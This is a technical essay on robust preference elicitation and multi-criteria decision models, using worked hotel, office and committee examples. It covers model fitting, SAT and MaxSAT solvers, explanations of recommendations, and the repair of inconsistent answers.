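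Every compatible rectangle contains the three accepted points, so it also contains the smallest box around them, which runs from 2 to 6 on both axes. Any point in this box is necessarily accepted. A point outside it could be rejected, because the box is itself a compatible rectangle. To find out whether that point could also be accepted, the analyst stretches the box just far enough to include it and checks whether the larger box contains a rejected point.

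| New point | Smallest box with the accepted points | Rejected point inside | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 2 to 6 by 2 to 6 | none | necessarily accepted |
| (9, 5) | 2 to 9 by 2 to 6 | (8, 4) | necessarily rejected |
| (7, 5) | 2 to 7 by 2 to 6 | none | open |
| (0, 4) | 0 to 6 by 2 to 6 | none | open |

A learned rectangle would give an answer for (7, 5), but the answer would depend on the rule used to select the rectangle. The smallest compatible rectangle rejects the point, and one that extends almost to (8, 4) accepts it. A right-hand edge halfway between 6 and 8 passes through the point.

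The last row shows a mistake in the lecture's argument for rejection. According to the slides, a new point must be rejected if, on one axis, a rejected example lies between it and an accepted one. On the horizontal axis, (1, 7) lies between (0, 4) and (2, 3), so this argument would reject (0, 4). But the box spanning 0 to 6 horizontally and 2 to 6 vertically contains (0, 4) and all the accepted points, and excludes both rejected ones. The argument is valid if the rejected example lies between the other two points on both axes, as (8, 4) does between (9, 5) and (2, 3).

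To use a learned rectangle, the analyst stores four numbers and makes at most four comparisons per point. The robust approach also needs only four numbers for the accepted examples, however many there are, because only the box around them matters. The rejected examples are harder to summarise, so the analyst keeps a list of them and may have to check all of it for each new point. The list can leave out any rejection that already follows from the other examples, as it would if the decision maker later rejected (9, 5).

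### Additive models

Under an additive model, each robust test of a pair of hotels is a linear program with one constraint per statement. Computers can solve such programs in polynomial time, so the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A program with a few dozen statements takes a small fraction of a second.

Learning an additive model by UTA also means solving a linear program, so reaching a single robust conclusion takes about as long as learning the whole model. The robust approach takes longer when it has to test many conclusions. Testing every pair in both directions takes 12 programs for four hotels, 380 for 20 and 999,000 for 1,000. At a hundredth of a second per program, 1,000 hotels would take nearly three hours. Dominance and transitivity settle some pairs without a program, and the traveller rarely needs every comparison. Checking whether one hotel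 is necessarily at least as good as the other 999 would take about ten seconds.

### Fitting a noncompensatory sorting model

The noncompensatory sorting model accepts a hotel that reaches the thresholds on a sufficient coalition of criteria. An analyst who already knows the thresholds can easily check whether any family of sufficient coalitions fits the examples. The criteria that an accepted hotel passes must form a sufficient coalition, and those that a rejected hotel passes must not. The examples contradict each other only if a rejected hotel passes every criterion that some accepted hotel passes. With 32 accepted and 32 rejected hotels, the analyst has 1,024 pairs to check.

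Finding the thresholds is harder. If 64 examples all have different scores on each of nine criteria, there are 65 relevant positions for each threshold and about 20 quadrillion combinations. *Accountable Approval Sorting*, by Belahcene, Chevaleyre and colleagues, proves that deciding whether any combination works is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for such problems, and none exists unless P = NP.

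Their proof turns any Boolean satisfiability (SAT) problem into a set of sorting examples. Solving a SAT problem means deciding whether some choice of true or false for each variable satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause is a condition such as "A is true or B is false". Each clause becomes a pair of options, one accepted and one rejected. Each variable becomes a criterion with three levels, so its threshold has only two useful positions, which stand for true and false. Further criteria handle all the other pairs of options. A sorting model then fits the examples exactly when some choice of true and false satisfies all the clauses. A fast method for fitting the model would therefore also solve SAT quickly.

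### Separating every accepted option from every rejected one

The same paper gives a theorem that makes it possible to look for a model without listing coalitions. A criterion separates an accepted option from a rejected one if the accepted option reaches the threshold on that criterion and the rejected one doesn't. By the theorem, a noncompensatory model fits the examples if and only if there are thresholds such that, for every pair of an accepted and a rejected option, at least one criterion separates them.

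If no criterion separates g from b, then b passes every criterion that g passes, so any rule that accepts g must also accept b. Conversely, suppose the thresholds separate every pair. The analyst can then declare a coalition sufficient exactly when, for some accepted option, it contains all the criteria that option passes. This rule accepts every accepted option. It also rejects every rejected option, because each accepted option passes at least one criterion that the rejected option fails.

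The traveller accepts P and rejects Q. P is better than Q only on comfort, so the comfort threshold must separate them, which puts it above 4 and no higher than 8. Suppose the traveller also rejects a hotel W that scores 9 for comfort and 4 for both commute and price. P is better than W only on price, so the price threshold must be above 4 and no higher than 5. These two thresholds are enough to separate P from both rejected hotels, so a model exists.

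A new hotel, Z, scores 10, 4 and 4. It scores higher than W on at least one criterion and no lower on any, so dominance is no reason to reject it. To find out whether Z could be acceptable, the analyst adds it to the accepted hotels and looks for thresholds again.

| Accepted | Rejected | Only criterion that can separate them | Where the threshold must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Q | comfort | above 4, at most 8 |
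| P | W | price | above 4, at most 5 |
| Z | Q | comfort | above 4, at most 10 |
| Z | W | comfort | above 9, at most 10 |

The first and last rows require different comfort thresholds, so no model accepts Z, which makes Z necessarily unacceptable. The traveller's answers about P and Q imply that a comfort score of 8 already passes, so raising the score from 9 to 10 can't help.

The analyst can prove any necessary assignment by showing that no model fits the opposite assignment. Proving that an assignment is open can be much easier, because two sets of thresholds are enough, one that accepts the hotel and one that rejects it, and anyone can check them quickly. A proof that no thresholds work may have to rule out a huge number of combinations. Ouerdane says in a lecture that there is "no easy answer" to what a short proof would look like in that case.

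Voting has the same asymmetry. In *Complexity of Terminating Preference Elicitation*, Walsh (2008) studies how hard it is to tell whether a candidate will win however the voters complete their rankings. Completing the rankings in two ways that give different winners shows that the result is still open. Showing that it is settled takes polynomial time under simple rules such as Borda. Under the single transferable vote, which eliminates the weakest candidate in each round, it is as hard as proving that a SAT problem has no solution.

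Walsh also proves that the difficulty of checking whether elicitation can stop may depend on how the votes are collected. In a knockout contest between four or more candidates, with votes of different weights, the check takes polynomial time if each voter has given either a full ranking or nothing. If voters have compared only some of the candidates, it is as hard as for the single transferable vote. An analyst who collects scattered comparisons to spare voters effort may therefore make it harder to tell when to stop asking.

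### Handing the problem to a SAT solver

NP-hardness concerns the hardest cases, and many practical ones are easier. SAT solvers can sometimes handle tens of thousands of variables and millions of clauses in a few seconds. The separation theorem translates directly into a SAT problem with two kinds of true-or-false variables. One kind states that option x passes on criterion i, and the other that criterion i separates g from b. The clauses require the following:

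- If an option passes on a criterion, every option with an equal or better score on it passes too.
- If a criterion separates g from b, then g passes on it.
- If a criterion separates g from b, then b does not pass on it.
- For every accepted g and rejected b, at least one criterion separates them.

The question about Z involves four hotels, three criteria and four pairs to separate, so the problem has 24 variables. The solver would report that the problem has no solution.

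*An efficient SAT formulation for learning multiple criteria non-compensatory sorting rules* (Belahcène, Labreuche and colleagues, 2017) presents an earlier encoding that instead uses one variable per coalition to indicate whether that coalition is sufficient. With nine criteria and 128 examples, half of them accepted, the coalition encoding needs 1,664 variables and the pairwise encoding 38,016. With 20 criteria, the coalition encoding needs more than a million variables and the pairwise encoding about 84,000.

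Both encodings assume that some model fits all the examples. If none does, an extension called MaxSAT searches for the model that fits the most examples.

### Solver experiments

Before these encodings, analysts who wanted an exact answer used mixed-integer programming, which is linear programming with some variables restricted to whole numbers. It works for MR-Sort, the version of the model in which criteria have weights. Belahcène and colleagues compared two mixed-integer programs with SAT on an ordinary laptop. One stopped at the first model it found, and the other looked for the model with the largest margin between sufficient and insufficient coalitions. They sorted examples into three classes using random MR-Sort rules, then timed how long each program took to find a model that reproduced the sorting.

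Tlili, Belahcène and colleagues later compared the two SAT encodings on a faster computer (*Learning non-compensatory sorting models using efficient SAT/MaxSAT formulations*, 2022). All the tests in the table used nine criteria and three classes.

| Study | Method | Examples | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belahcène and colleagues | SAT, coalition encoding | 64 | 2.4 s |
| Belahcène and colleagues | Mixed-integer program, first model | 64 | 3.1 s |
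| Belahcène and colleagues | Mixed-integer program, clearest margin | 64 | 130 s |
| Tlili and colleagues | SAT, coalition encoding | 128 | 0.13 s |
| Tlili and colleagues | SAT, pairwise encoding | 128 | 0.34 s |

The first two methods had similar median times, but the SAT solver was more reliable. It never failed and took nearly the same time on every problem, whereas the slowest tenth of runs with the first mixed-integer program took about a thousand times as long as the fastest tenth. That program failed to return a model in 42% of cases with 128 examples, and the program that looked for the clearest margin failed in 48% of cases with 13 criteria.

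Most of these failures happened because a program reached the one-hour limit. In some of the smaller problems, however, the first mixed-integer program wrongly reported in up to 8% of cases that no model existed. This error is a nuisance when the analyst is learning a model, but it is worse in robust elicitation, where a necessary assignment is proved by finding that no model exists. The error would then produce a false conclusion that looks certain.

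Mixed-integer programs have remained usable for problems of moderate size. In the thesis, Ouerdane reports that a more recent program took less than three minutes with 200 examples and nine criteria, even when it had to determine whether high, low or intermediate scores were best on up to four criteria.

A fast solver doesn't make the learned model less arbitrary. The SAT solver returned the first compatible model it found, from a larger family than MR-Sort. In the baseline test, nine-tenths of the models from the first mixed-integer program agreed with the true rule better than about half of the SAT solver's models did.

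With the coalition encoding, computing time doubles with each extra criterion and grows in proportion to the number of examples. Belahcène and colleagues give a rule of thumb of ten seconds for 11 criteria and 100 examples, which would mean almost an hour and a half for 20 criteria and the same number of examples. With the pairwise encoding, the time grows only in proportion to the number of criteria, but it quadruples when the number of examples doubles. For about 100 examples, Ouerdane recommends the coalition encoding below roughly ten criteria and the pairwise one above roughly twelve.

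All these timings come from problems that had a solution, because a model had generated the examples. A robust conclusion requires proving that a problem has no solution, and neither study measured how long that takes. It may take much longer, since the solver must rule out every possible model instead of stopping at the first one that fits. The timings are therefore good evidence of how long learning takes, but only a rough guide to how long robust sorting takes.

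### What the analyst can compute in advance

The analyst can sometimes compile robust conclusions into a table too. If the traveller's thresholds are known, the noncompensatory model with three criteria has only eight coalitions. The traveller's answers about P and Q settle six of them and leave two unknown. A table with eight entries gives the robust answer for any hotel, however many examples were used to build it. With ten criteria the table has 1,024 entries, which is still small.

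For a weighted sum, the analyst can store the corners of the compatible set and test any pair of hotels at those corners instead of solving a linear program. But the number of corners can grow very quickly. If 20 parameters can each vary independently between two limits, the compatible set is described by only 40 constraints but has more than a million corners. It is then better to keep the statements and solve a linear program when a question comes up.

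A few stored models can also save computation. If two of them rank P and S differently, the analyst knows that this pair is open. Only pairs on which all the stored models agree need a linear program. The stored models can't replace that program, because even 10,000 sampled models may miss the few that disagree.

In sorting, the learned model halves the number of tests. If it accepts a hotel, the analyst already knows that acceptance is possible and only has to test whether rejection is possible too. Sorting 1,000 new hotels into two classes robustly would then take 1,000 tests. If proving that no model exists takes no longer than finding one, that is about two minutes at 0.13 seconds per test, or 40 minutes at 2.4 seconds.

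Necessary conclusions still hold after any consistent new statement, so the analyst only has to retest the open cases. A learned model may stop fitting after a single answer, and then the analyst has to compute a new one. The speed of a learned model therefore helps most once questioning has ended and the same model has to score many options.

Both approaches are usually fast enough for an interview. Participants in the hospital study took almost 19 seconds to compare two policies, so a robust check that takes a second or two would hardly have delayed them. That delay would be a problem for a booking site that has to rank hundreds of hotels for each of thousands of simultaneous visitors, all with their own statements. The site could rank the full list with a learned model and run the robust tests only on the first ten hotels, which takes at most 90 linear programs per visitor.

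## Tracing a recommendation back to what was said

A traveller who gets a recommendation may want to know the reason for it, and may have to give that reason to the employer paying for the room. In *A Model for Accountable Ordinal Sorting* (2017), Belahcene, Labreuche and colleagues call a recommendation accountable if the recipient can defend it to sceptics. This is stricter than transparency, which only requires access to the algorithm. It also differs from trust, which means leaving the decision to a system because it is usually right.

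### What each approach can show

Ouerdane argues in *Designing and computing explanations for comparisons inferred from an additive value model* that recommendations from additive models are not self-evident, though people sometimes treat them as if they were. According to the 2026 talk, one reason is that the model adds up values and compares the totals, whereas people usually compare two options directly, one criterion against another.

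With a measured model, the analyst can make that direct comparison in the traveller's own terms. P is 5 comfort points better than S, 2 commute points worse and 4 price points worse. The traveller said that 4 commute points are worth 2 comfort points, as are 4 price points. S's advantages are therefore worth 3 comfort points, 1 for commute and 2 for price, while P's advantage is worth 5. Each figure comes from an answer, including the commute scores, which came from the standard sequence. A traveller who had carelessly said that 4 price points are worth 5 comfort points would see that figure in the explanation and could correct it. The analyst can also say what would reverse the result. S would win if its comfort score were above 5 instead of 3.

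Explanations from a learned model look just as complete. At the Chebyshev centre, (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), P gains 3 points over S on comfort and loses 1.2 on the other two criteria. But comfort has a weight of 0.6 because this point is the centre of the largest circle that fits in the triangle. Other compatible weights put S first, so the analyst can trace the recommendation back to the weights but no further.

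With the robust approach, the analyst can't say that P is better than S, but can show the traveller two sets of weights that explain why the question is open. The analyst can say that P is at least as good as R, and can prove it without mentioning any weights.

### Deriving "P over R" from "P over Q"

Subtract the scores of Q from those of P, and do the same for R:

- P − Q = (4, −4, −1)
- P − R = (2, −2, 3)

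The traveller's statement means that a gain of 4 comfort points makes up for a loss of 4 commute points and 1 price point. In a weighted sum, half of that trade is then acceptable too, so 2 comfort points make up for 2 commute points and half a price point. Compared with R, P offers exactly this gain on comfort and this loss on commute. And P isn't half a point worse on price but 3 points better, a difference of 3.5 points in its favour:

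(2, −2, 3) = ½ · (4, −4, −1) + (0, 0, 3.5).

So P is at least as good as R for anyone who prefers P to Q, likes lower prices and has preferences that a weighted sum can represent. The traveller can check the derivation by hand.

Farkas' lemma, a theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees a proof of this kind for every necessary preference in a weighted sum. Let d1, ..., dm be the score differences in the traveller's statements, and let c be the score difference between a and b. Then a is necessarily at least as good as b exactly when

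c = λ1·d1 + ... + λm·dm + (μ1, ..., μn),

where none of the multipliers λ or the extra points μ is negative. One direction is simple addition: if every term on the right has a non-negative value, so does c. The other direction is the useful one. If no such multipliers exist, then some set of weights agrees with every statement and still ranks b above a.

The analyst can therefore always justify the answer, whichever way it turns out. A necessary preference has a list of multipliers, and any other pair has a counterexample, such as (0.2, 0, 0.8) for P and S. Finding either is easy, because the multipliers solve the dual of the linear program that tests the pair. (The dual is a second program that has the same optimal value as the first, and solvers usually return both solutions together.)

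*Explaining robust additive utility models by sequences of preference swaps* (Belahcene, Labreuche and colleagues, 2015) extends the result to any non-decreasing value functions. The unknowns are then the values of the steps between neighbouring scores in the statements. A gain counts only for the steps it covers completely, but a loss counts for every step it covers even partly.

This rule explains why P over R stops being necessary when the value functions can be nonlinear. The traveller's statement covers the comfort step from 4 to 8, but P's advantage over R runs only from 6 to 8. All the value of that step may lie between 4 and 6, in which case P's advantage is worth nothing. The loss on commute, from 5 to 3, lies within the step from 3 to 7 and counts in full, and nothing in the statement can offset it. The first derivation relied on a weighted sum when it used the word "half".

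### When the algebra is hard to follow

The hotel proof uses one statement and one extra gain. With n criteria, a weighted-sum proof never needs more than n statements and gains in total, but with ten criteria it could combine ten statements, each multiplied by an awkward fraction, which few people would find convincing.

Even a small case can be difficult. In an example from Belahcene and colleagues, someone who is choosing an office has made three comparisons, which amount to the following:

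1. A short commute and more space are together worth at least as much as a gym and a low cost.
2. A gym and more space are together worth at least as much as a short commute.
3. A low cost is worth at least as much as a gym and more space together.

These inequalities imply that more space and a low cost are together worth at least as much as a short commute and a gym. To prove it, we add the first to twice the second and twice the third, then cancel whatever appears on both sides. The proof is correct, but it doesn't feel like a reason.

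Labreuche, Maudet and Ouerdane (2012), in *Justifying Dominating Options when Preferential Information is Incomplete*, study the same three inequalities, with weights of criteria in place of the features of an office. They sort conclusions into four levels of difficulty:

- The person said it.
- It follows by strengthening the better side or weakening the worse one. A low cost beats more space alone, since it beats more space and a gym together.
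- It follows by adding up statements, each used once. A low cost beats a gym and more space, which beat a short commute, so a low cost beats a short commute.
- It requires using some statement more than once, as in the proof above.

One of their examples lists the multipliers for this last proof as 1, 2 and 1 instead of 1, 2 and 2, which gives a different inequality. A reader could easily miss the error, and a decision maker would have little chance of catching one like it.

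Labreuche and colleagues also show that leaving out facts can make an explanation harder. Suppose one office has a gym, more space and a lower cost than another, and loses only on commute. The second statement directly shows that the first office is better. If the explanation leaves out the gym, it must hold even if the gym counts against the first office, and showing that takes the whole calculation.

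The analyst can also leave out the multipliers and name only the statements that matter. *Preferential reducts and constructs in robust multiple criteria ranking and sorting* (Kadziński, Corrente and colleagues, 2014) defines a preferential reduct as a set of statements that implies a conclusion but no longer does if any of them is removed. To find one, the analyst removes the statements one at a time and puts a statement back if the conclusion no longer follows without it. If the traveller has said "P over Q" and "Q over S", the reduct for P over S contains both statements, and the one for P over R contains only the first.

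A conclusion can have several reducts. Kadziński and colleagues ranked 24 countries by how democratic they are, using five comparisons. Papua New Guinea came out necessarily at least as high as Malaysia, and this conclusion had two reducts. One combined Fiji over Thailand with the Philippines over Mongolia. The other combined the Philippines over Mongolia with Japan over South Korea and Kyrgyzstan over Kazakhstan. Only the comparison of the Philippines with Mongolia appears in both, so it is the only one whose withdrawal would by itself undo the conclusion. Decision makers who dislike a result can use a reduct to see which of their statements to reconsider, but not to see how a comparison between Fiji and Thailand bears on Malaysia.

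### Chains of simple swaps

Belahcene and colleagues propose breaking a difficult comparison into steps that each involve only two criteria. A preference swap makes an option worse on one criterion and better on another, and the original is at least as good as the result under every compatible model. These necessary preferences are transitive, so a chain of swaps proves that the first option in the chain is at least as good as the last. A chain may also include dominance steps, which need no argument.

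For P and R, one swap is enough:

- P scores (8, 3, 5). A hotel with (6, 5, 5) is 2 points worse on comfort and 2 points better on commute. The traveller's statement implies that comfort points are worth at least as much as commute points, so P is at least as good.
- R scores (6, 5, 2). It is the same as that hotel, except that it costs more.

The office example needs two swaps. The first office is 45 minutes away, has no gym, measures 450 m² and costs €5,000. The second is 15 minutes away, has a gym, measures 180 m² and costs €12,500. The person would rather pay €5,000 and travel for 45 minutes than pay €12,500 and travel for 15. They would also rather have 450 m² without a gym than 180 m² with one. The first swap uses the second and third statements once each, and the second swap uses all three once each. Together they use each statement as many times as the full proof did, so the chain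 is the same proof split into two steps.

If the statements refer to only two levels on each criterion, such as gym or no gym, a chain exists exactly when the analyst can pair each disadvantage of the recommended option with a different advantage that necessarily outweighs it. Each swap uses up one advantage and one disadvantage, so with ten criteria the chain has at most five swaps, plus one or two dominance steps. The analyst can find the chain quickly by testing each advantage against each disadvantage, which takes at most 25 linear programs for ten criteria, and then matching them up.

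Some necessary preferences have no such chain. The first statement about offices implies that a short commute, a gym and more space are together worth at least as much as a low cost. But the statements don't establish that any one of the three is worth that much alone, so none of them can be paired with a low cost. Belahcene and colleagues prove that every necessary preference has a chain if all the decision maker's statements are themselves swaps between two criteria with two levels each. An analyst who expects to have to explain the results therefore has a reason to ask about such swaps from the start.

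With more than two levels, a chain can be any length, even with only three criteria. Suppose a traveller starts from a hotel that scores (10, 10, 0) for comfort, commute and price, and makes ten statements. Raising the price score from 0 to 1 isn't worth a point of comfort, raising it from 1 to 2 isn't worth a point of commute, raising it from 2 to 3 isn't worth another point of comfort, and so on. Together, the statements imply that the first hotel is at least as good as one that scores (5, 5, 10).

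In a weighted sum, a price point has the same value everywhere, so two swaps of five points each would prove this. But under general value functions, each point can have a different value and no statement covers more than one, so the shortest chain has ten steps. A finer scale would make the chain longer, and nobody is likely to follow 40 steps, however easy each one is.

When no chain of necessary swaps exists, *Questionable Stepwise Explanations for a Robust Additive Preference Model* allows steps that hold in only some of the compatible models. In Ouerdane's example, one hotel has wifi and is close to the city, and another has breakfast and a low tourist tax. A traveller's earlier statements imply that the first hotel is at least as good. The explanation is that the traveller prefers wifi to a low tax, and *might* prefer being close to the city over having breakfast. Only the first step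 follows from what the traveller said.

I think it is better to ask the traveller about this than to present it as an explanation. If the traveller agrees that location matters more than breakfast, the chain becomes a proof. If not, the recommendation still stands, but the reason given for it was wrong, and the traveller may well reject both.

### Covering explanations

When a model's weights are known, an analyst can also explain its recommendation in small steps. Manuel Amoussou and colleagues (2026) developed covering explanations for this case, and Ouerdane's talk presents them. The analyst divides the advantages and disadvantages of the recommended option into arguments. Every disadvantage belongs to exactly one argument, no advantage appears twice, and in each argument the advantages outweigh the disadvantages.

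In one example, the model compares two medical students on their marks in seven subjects and prefers student X to student Y. Multiplying the difference in marks in each subject by that subject's weight gives the following.

| Subject | Weighted difference, X minus Y |
|---|---|
| Anatomy | 0 |
| Biology | +126 |
| Chemistry | −70 |
| Diagnosis | −60 |
| Epidemiology | −54 |
| Forensic pathology | +40 |
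| Genetics | +36 |

X's better mark in biology outweighs the worse marks in diagnosis and epidemiology (126 against 114). The better marks in forensic pathology and genetics together outweigh the worse one in chemistry (76 against 70). The explanation mentions marks but no weights, and a teacher who disagrees can say which of the two arguments is wrong.

Swaps alone couldn't explain this result, because neither forensic pathology nor genetics alone outweighs any of the three disadvantages. Amoussou and colleagues therefore allow one advantage to cover several disadvantages, and several advantages to cover one. They leave out arguments that weigh two advantages against two disadvantages, which people find harder to judge.

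The extra freedom makes explanations harder to compute. With one-to-one arguments, the analyst can match the largest disadvantage with the largest advantage, the second largest with the second largest, and so on. Once an argument can contain two advantages or two disadvantages, the task is more like packing boxes, since biology's 126 points can offset some pairs of disadvantages but not others. Deciding whether an explanation exists is then NP-complete; fitting a noncompensatory sorting model is also NP-hard. This matters little in practice, since an integer program found a shortest explanation in well under a second on synthetic problems with up to 40 criteria.

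Combining both kinds of argument explained more than 90% of the comparisons in the synthetic data, and the share seemed to approach 100% as the number of criteria grew. Ouerdane also reports a test on a logistic regression, a statistical model that adds up weighted scores. The model used nine measurements of a tissue sample to estimate how likely a tumour was to be malignant, and covering explanations existed for more than 99% of the comparisons between patients.

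These percentages measure how often an explanation exists, whether or not it is right about the person. If an analyst picked the weights by a selection rule, the arguments based on them are just as arbitrary. Under (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), the analyst could tell the traveller that P's extra comfort outweighs S's shorter commute and lower price. That is clear and plausible, but nothing the traveller said implies it. Because the explanation doesn't show the weights, the traveller is also less likely to ask where they came from.

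### A committee that accepts and rejects candidates

An auditor may ask a committee whether all its decisions followed the announced rule, and a rejected candidate may ask why they were rejected. Publishing every vote would answer both questions, but votes are often confidential. *Accountable Approval Sorting* (Belahcene et al.) works out how much the committee has to reveal.

The rule is the noncompensatory sorting model, with committee members in place of criteria. Each member ranks the candidates and approves those above a personal cut-off. The sufficient coalitions, meaning the groups of members whose approval is enough to accept a candidate, are the same for every candidate. In the example, five members each approve their top three of six candidates, and a candidate needs three approvals to be accepted. The committee accepts A, B and C and rejects D, E and F.

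The committee can satisfy the auditor by using the separation theorem from the previous section. For each pair of an accepted and a rejected candidate, the table lists one member who approved the accepted candidate but not the rejected one.

| | D rejected | E rejected | F rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A accepted | member 1 | member 1 | member 4 |
| B accepted | member 1 | member 1 | member 2 |
| C accepted | member 2 | member 4 | member 2 |

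The committee reveals 12 of its 30 votes, all from members 1, 2 and 4. The auditor learns nothing about how members 3 and 5 voted, and doesn't have to solve an NP-hard problem to check the result. However, for any size of committee, Belahcene and colleagues construct a case in which the proof has to involve every member.

The proof shows that the rule could have produced these decisions, but not that the committee followed it. Any fixed family of sufficient coalitions would pass, so an auditor needs more evidence to confirm that the committee required three approvals. The auditor also has to know that the 12 votes are genuine. If no such table exists, the committee can't have applied the same rule to all the candidates.

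Now suppose the six decisions are past cases and a new candidate, X, asks why the committee said no. The committee can answer that accepting X would contradict those cases. If it had accepted X, some member would have to separate each of these pairs:

- C, accepted, from E, rejected
- X from D, rejected
- X from F, rejected

Members 1, 2 and 3 can't separate any of the three pairs, because each ranks the rejected candidate higher in all of them. Members 4 and 5 can each separate at most one pair, because a cut-off that separates one doesn't separate the others. Together they can separate at most two of the three pairs, so the past cases force the rejection. Hotel Z in the previous section failed for the same reason.

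This argument reveals how all five members ranked some of the candidates relative to one another, but not any approvals or which coalitions are sufficient. A member may consider those rankings just as private as their approvals. The problem is smaller if the points of view are exam marks instead of people, although the other candidates might still object. Belahcene and colleagues leave open whether every forced decision has a proof of this form.

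Past decisions don't always determine the outcome. Accepting another candidate, Y, would be consistent with all six decisions, and so would rejecting Y. The committee could adopt a default, such as accepting anyone whose rejection isn't forced, or it could vote on Y and then reveal a few individual votes to explain the result. If only members 2 and 5 approve Y, the committee can point out that both also approved E, whom it rejected. This explanation reveals five votes, the three against Y and the two for E.

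The 2017 model uses only past cases, with no weights, cut-offs or thresholds between classes. Belahcene and colleagues give it two design principles, "no jargon" and "no arbitrariness". In their example, a new object deserves at least two stars because it beats a two-star object on the same three criteria on which a three-star object beats a one-star object. This analogy is easy to follow, but other comparisons in the example imply that the same object must have at least three stars and at most two, so the model can't assign it to any class.

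### Do explanations help people?

Most of this research measures whether an explanation exists, how long it is and how quickly a computer can find it. In 2015, Belahcene and colleagues wrote that they had not yet tested parts of their method empirically, such as the order in which to present the swaps. They expected the results to depend on the situation, because someone justifying a decision to a committee may need a different explanation from someone deciding alone.

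Research on recommender systems has tested explanations on people, but mainly to see whether they make people accept a recommendation. Belahcene and colleagues cite evidence that they do. Labreuche and colleagues mention a well-known study of film recommendations, in which one very effective explanation was that the system had been right 80% of the time in the past. That may be a good reason to watch the film, but it isn't based on anything the viewer said. Acceptance is therefore weak evidence that traceability helps people. A fluent explanation of arbitrary weights might also persuade them, and in that case it would do harm.

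A more recent paper, *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* (Foschini, 2026), treats the choice of an explanation as itself a multi-criteria problem, since a good explanation has to do well on several measures at once. The program shows a person pairs of explanations for steps in Sudokus and logic-grid puzzles and learns which kind they prefer. A new method of choosing the pairs led to better explanations than the standard method, with both simulated and real users.

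This suggests that a program can learn which step-by-step explanations people prefer. It is only indirect evidence about hotels or committees, because a puzzle's correct answer doesn't depend on preferences that the person could misstate. People may also like an explanation without being any better at spotting a mistake in it. A more direct test would give travellers a recommendation that depends on one answer they didn't mean to give, and count how many notice the mistake when shown the weights, a chain of swaps or no explanation.

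## Handling contradictory answers and a model that does not fit

Sometimes the answers themselves show that something is wrong. Suppose the traveller prefers P to Q and then adds that R is strictly better than P. As the previous section showed, P − R is half of P − Q plus 3.5 price points, so every weighted sum gives

U(P) − U(R) = ½ · [U(P) − U(Q)] + 3.5 · w3.

If P is at least as good as Q, neither term on the right is negative, so no weights can make R strictly better than P. Either one of the statements is a mistake, or the traveller means both and the weighted sum is the wrong family of models.

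### How each approach treats a wrong answer

A planned set of questions with none to spare can't reveal an error. For example, two trade-off answers set the hotel model's two free weights, and any two positive amounts would have produced valid weights. In a standard sequence, a wrong answer also shifts every later point. To detect an error, the analyst has to ask at least one question whose answer the model already predicts.

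A learned model absorbs the error as a residual. In the earlier example with a margin of 0.4, the linear program kept "P over Q" and reversed "R over P" because violating the first statement would have left a larger residual, not because the first statement is more believable. P and Q differ by four points on comfort and commute, and P and R by only two.

The robust approach ends with an empty compatible set, which is at least a clear warning. A wrong answer that contradicts no other answer is more dangerous. Suppose the traveller's real weights are (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), which make Q worth 6.3, S 5.0, R 4.9 and P 4.2. The traveller misreads a figure and says "P over Q". The analyst concludes that P is necessarily at least as good as R, which is false, and then asks "P or S?". The traveller truthfully answers S. Every remaining model ranks S first, so the worst possible loss across these models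 is zero and the analyst stops asking questions. The traveller books S and loses 1.3 points compared with Q.

Asking more questions of the same kind wouldn't have helped because, as Adam and Destercke note, the current-solution strategy guarantees that some compatible models remain after each answer. Choosing the wrong family of models can do the same damage even when every answer is correct. A traveller who prefers R to P and P to Q, but has only mentioned preferring P to Q, will also be told that P is "necessarily" at least as good as R. The robust approach is therefore cautious only if both the statements and the family are right.

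### Five responses to one contradiction

The table compares five ways of dealing with "P over Q" and "R over P", ignoring ties. The first four keep the weighted sum.

| Response | Hotels that can come first | Open pairs | When the conclusions are reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw "R over P" | P, S | 4 | "P over Q" is right and a weighted sum fits |
| Withdraw "P over Q" | Q | 2 | "R over P" is right and a weighted sum fits |
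| Accept the smallest total error | P | 0 | The best-fitting weights rank the hotels as the traveller would |
| Assume that one answer in ten is wrong | P, narrowly | 0 | On average, if the assumed probabilities are right |
| Allow any non-decreasing value functions | R, S | 3 | Both statements are right and an additive model fits |

The traveller ranked R above P and P above Q, yet none of the first four responses can recommend R.

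### Withdrawing as little as possible

With many statements, the analyst needs a program to find out which ones conflict. Mousseau, Figueira and colleagues (2003), in *Resolving inconsistencies among constraints on the parameters of an MCDA model*, assume that the statements were consistent until the latest one arrived. Withdrawing the latest statement is then always one solution. To find the others, the analyst keeps it and proceeds as follows:

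1. Give each earlier statement a switch that is 0 if the statement stays and 1 if it goes.
2. Find the smallest number of switches that must be 1 for some model to fit the rest.
3. Record this set of statements, forbid any solution that contains it, and solve the problem again.
4. Stop when no solution remains or the sets become too large to be useful.

In one example with eight constraints, the eighth causes the conflict. The analyst can remove the conflict by dropping the eighth constraint, the first and second, the second and third, or the third to sixth. The decision maker chooses which to drop, because they may prefer giving up two unimportant statements to giving up one important one.

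For the hotels, each repair withdraws one statement, so counting withdrawn statements doesn't help to choose between them. An analyst who doesn't want to choose could accept only the conclusions that both repairs support. But one repair puts P above Q and R, and the other reverses both comparisons, so all six pairs would remain undecided.

In sorting, the decision maker can weaken a statement instead of withdrawing it. Mousseau, Dias and Figueira (2006), in *Dealing with inconsistent judgments in multiple criteria sorting models*, give an example with 11 sorted options, seven criteria and five categories, for which they found 11 minimal repairs. One repair widened the range of categories allowed for five options, including one that went from "the worst category" to "any category but the best". This restores consistency, but the statement about that option now rules out very little.

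They also let the decision maker say how confident they are in each statement, and first look for repairs that change only the statements given the lowest confidence. In their example, no such repair existed.

### MaxSAT and error budgets

For noncompensatory sorting, Tlili and colleagues use MaxSAT to find a model that reproduces as many examples as possible. Ouerdane explains that the solver must satisfy the rules that define the model, but each example has a switch that lets the solver ignore it for a penalty.

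Suppose the traveller accepts P and Z and rejects Q and W, using the two extra hotels from the section on computing time. No model fits all four examples, but if any one is left out, a model fits the other three. The solver finds such a model, and which example it leaves out is arbitrary unless the analyst gives the examples different weights. The model classifies every new hotel, but without the guarantee of the robust approach. To be more cautious, the analyst would have to check every largest group of examples that a model can fit and accept only the assignments on which all the resulting models agree.

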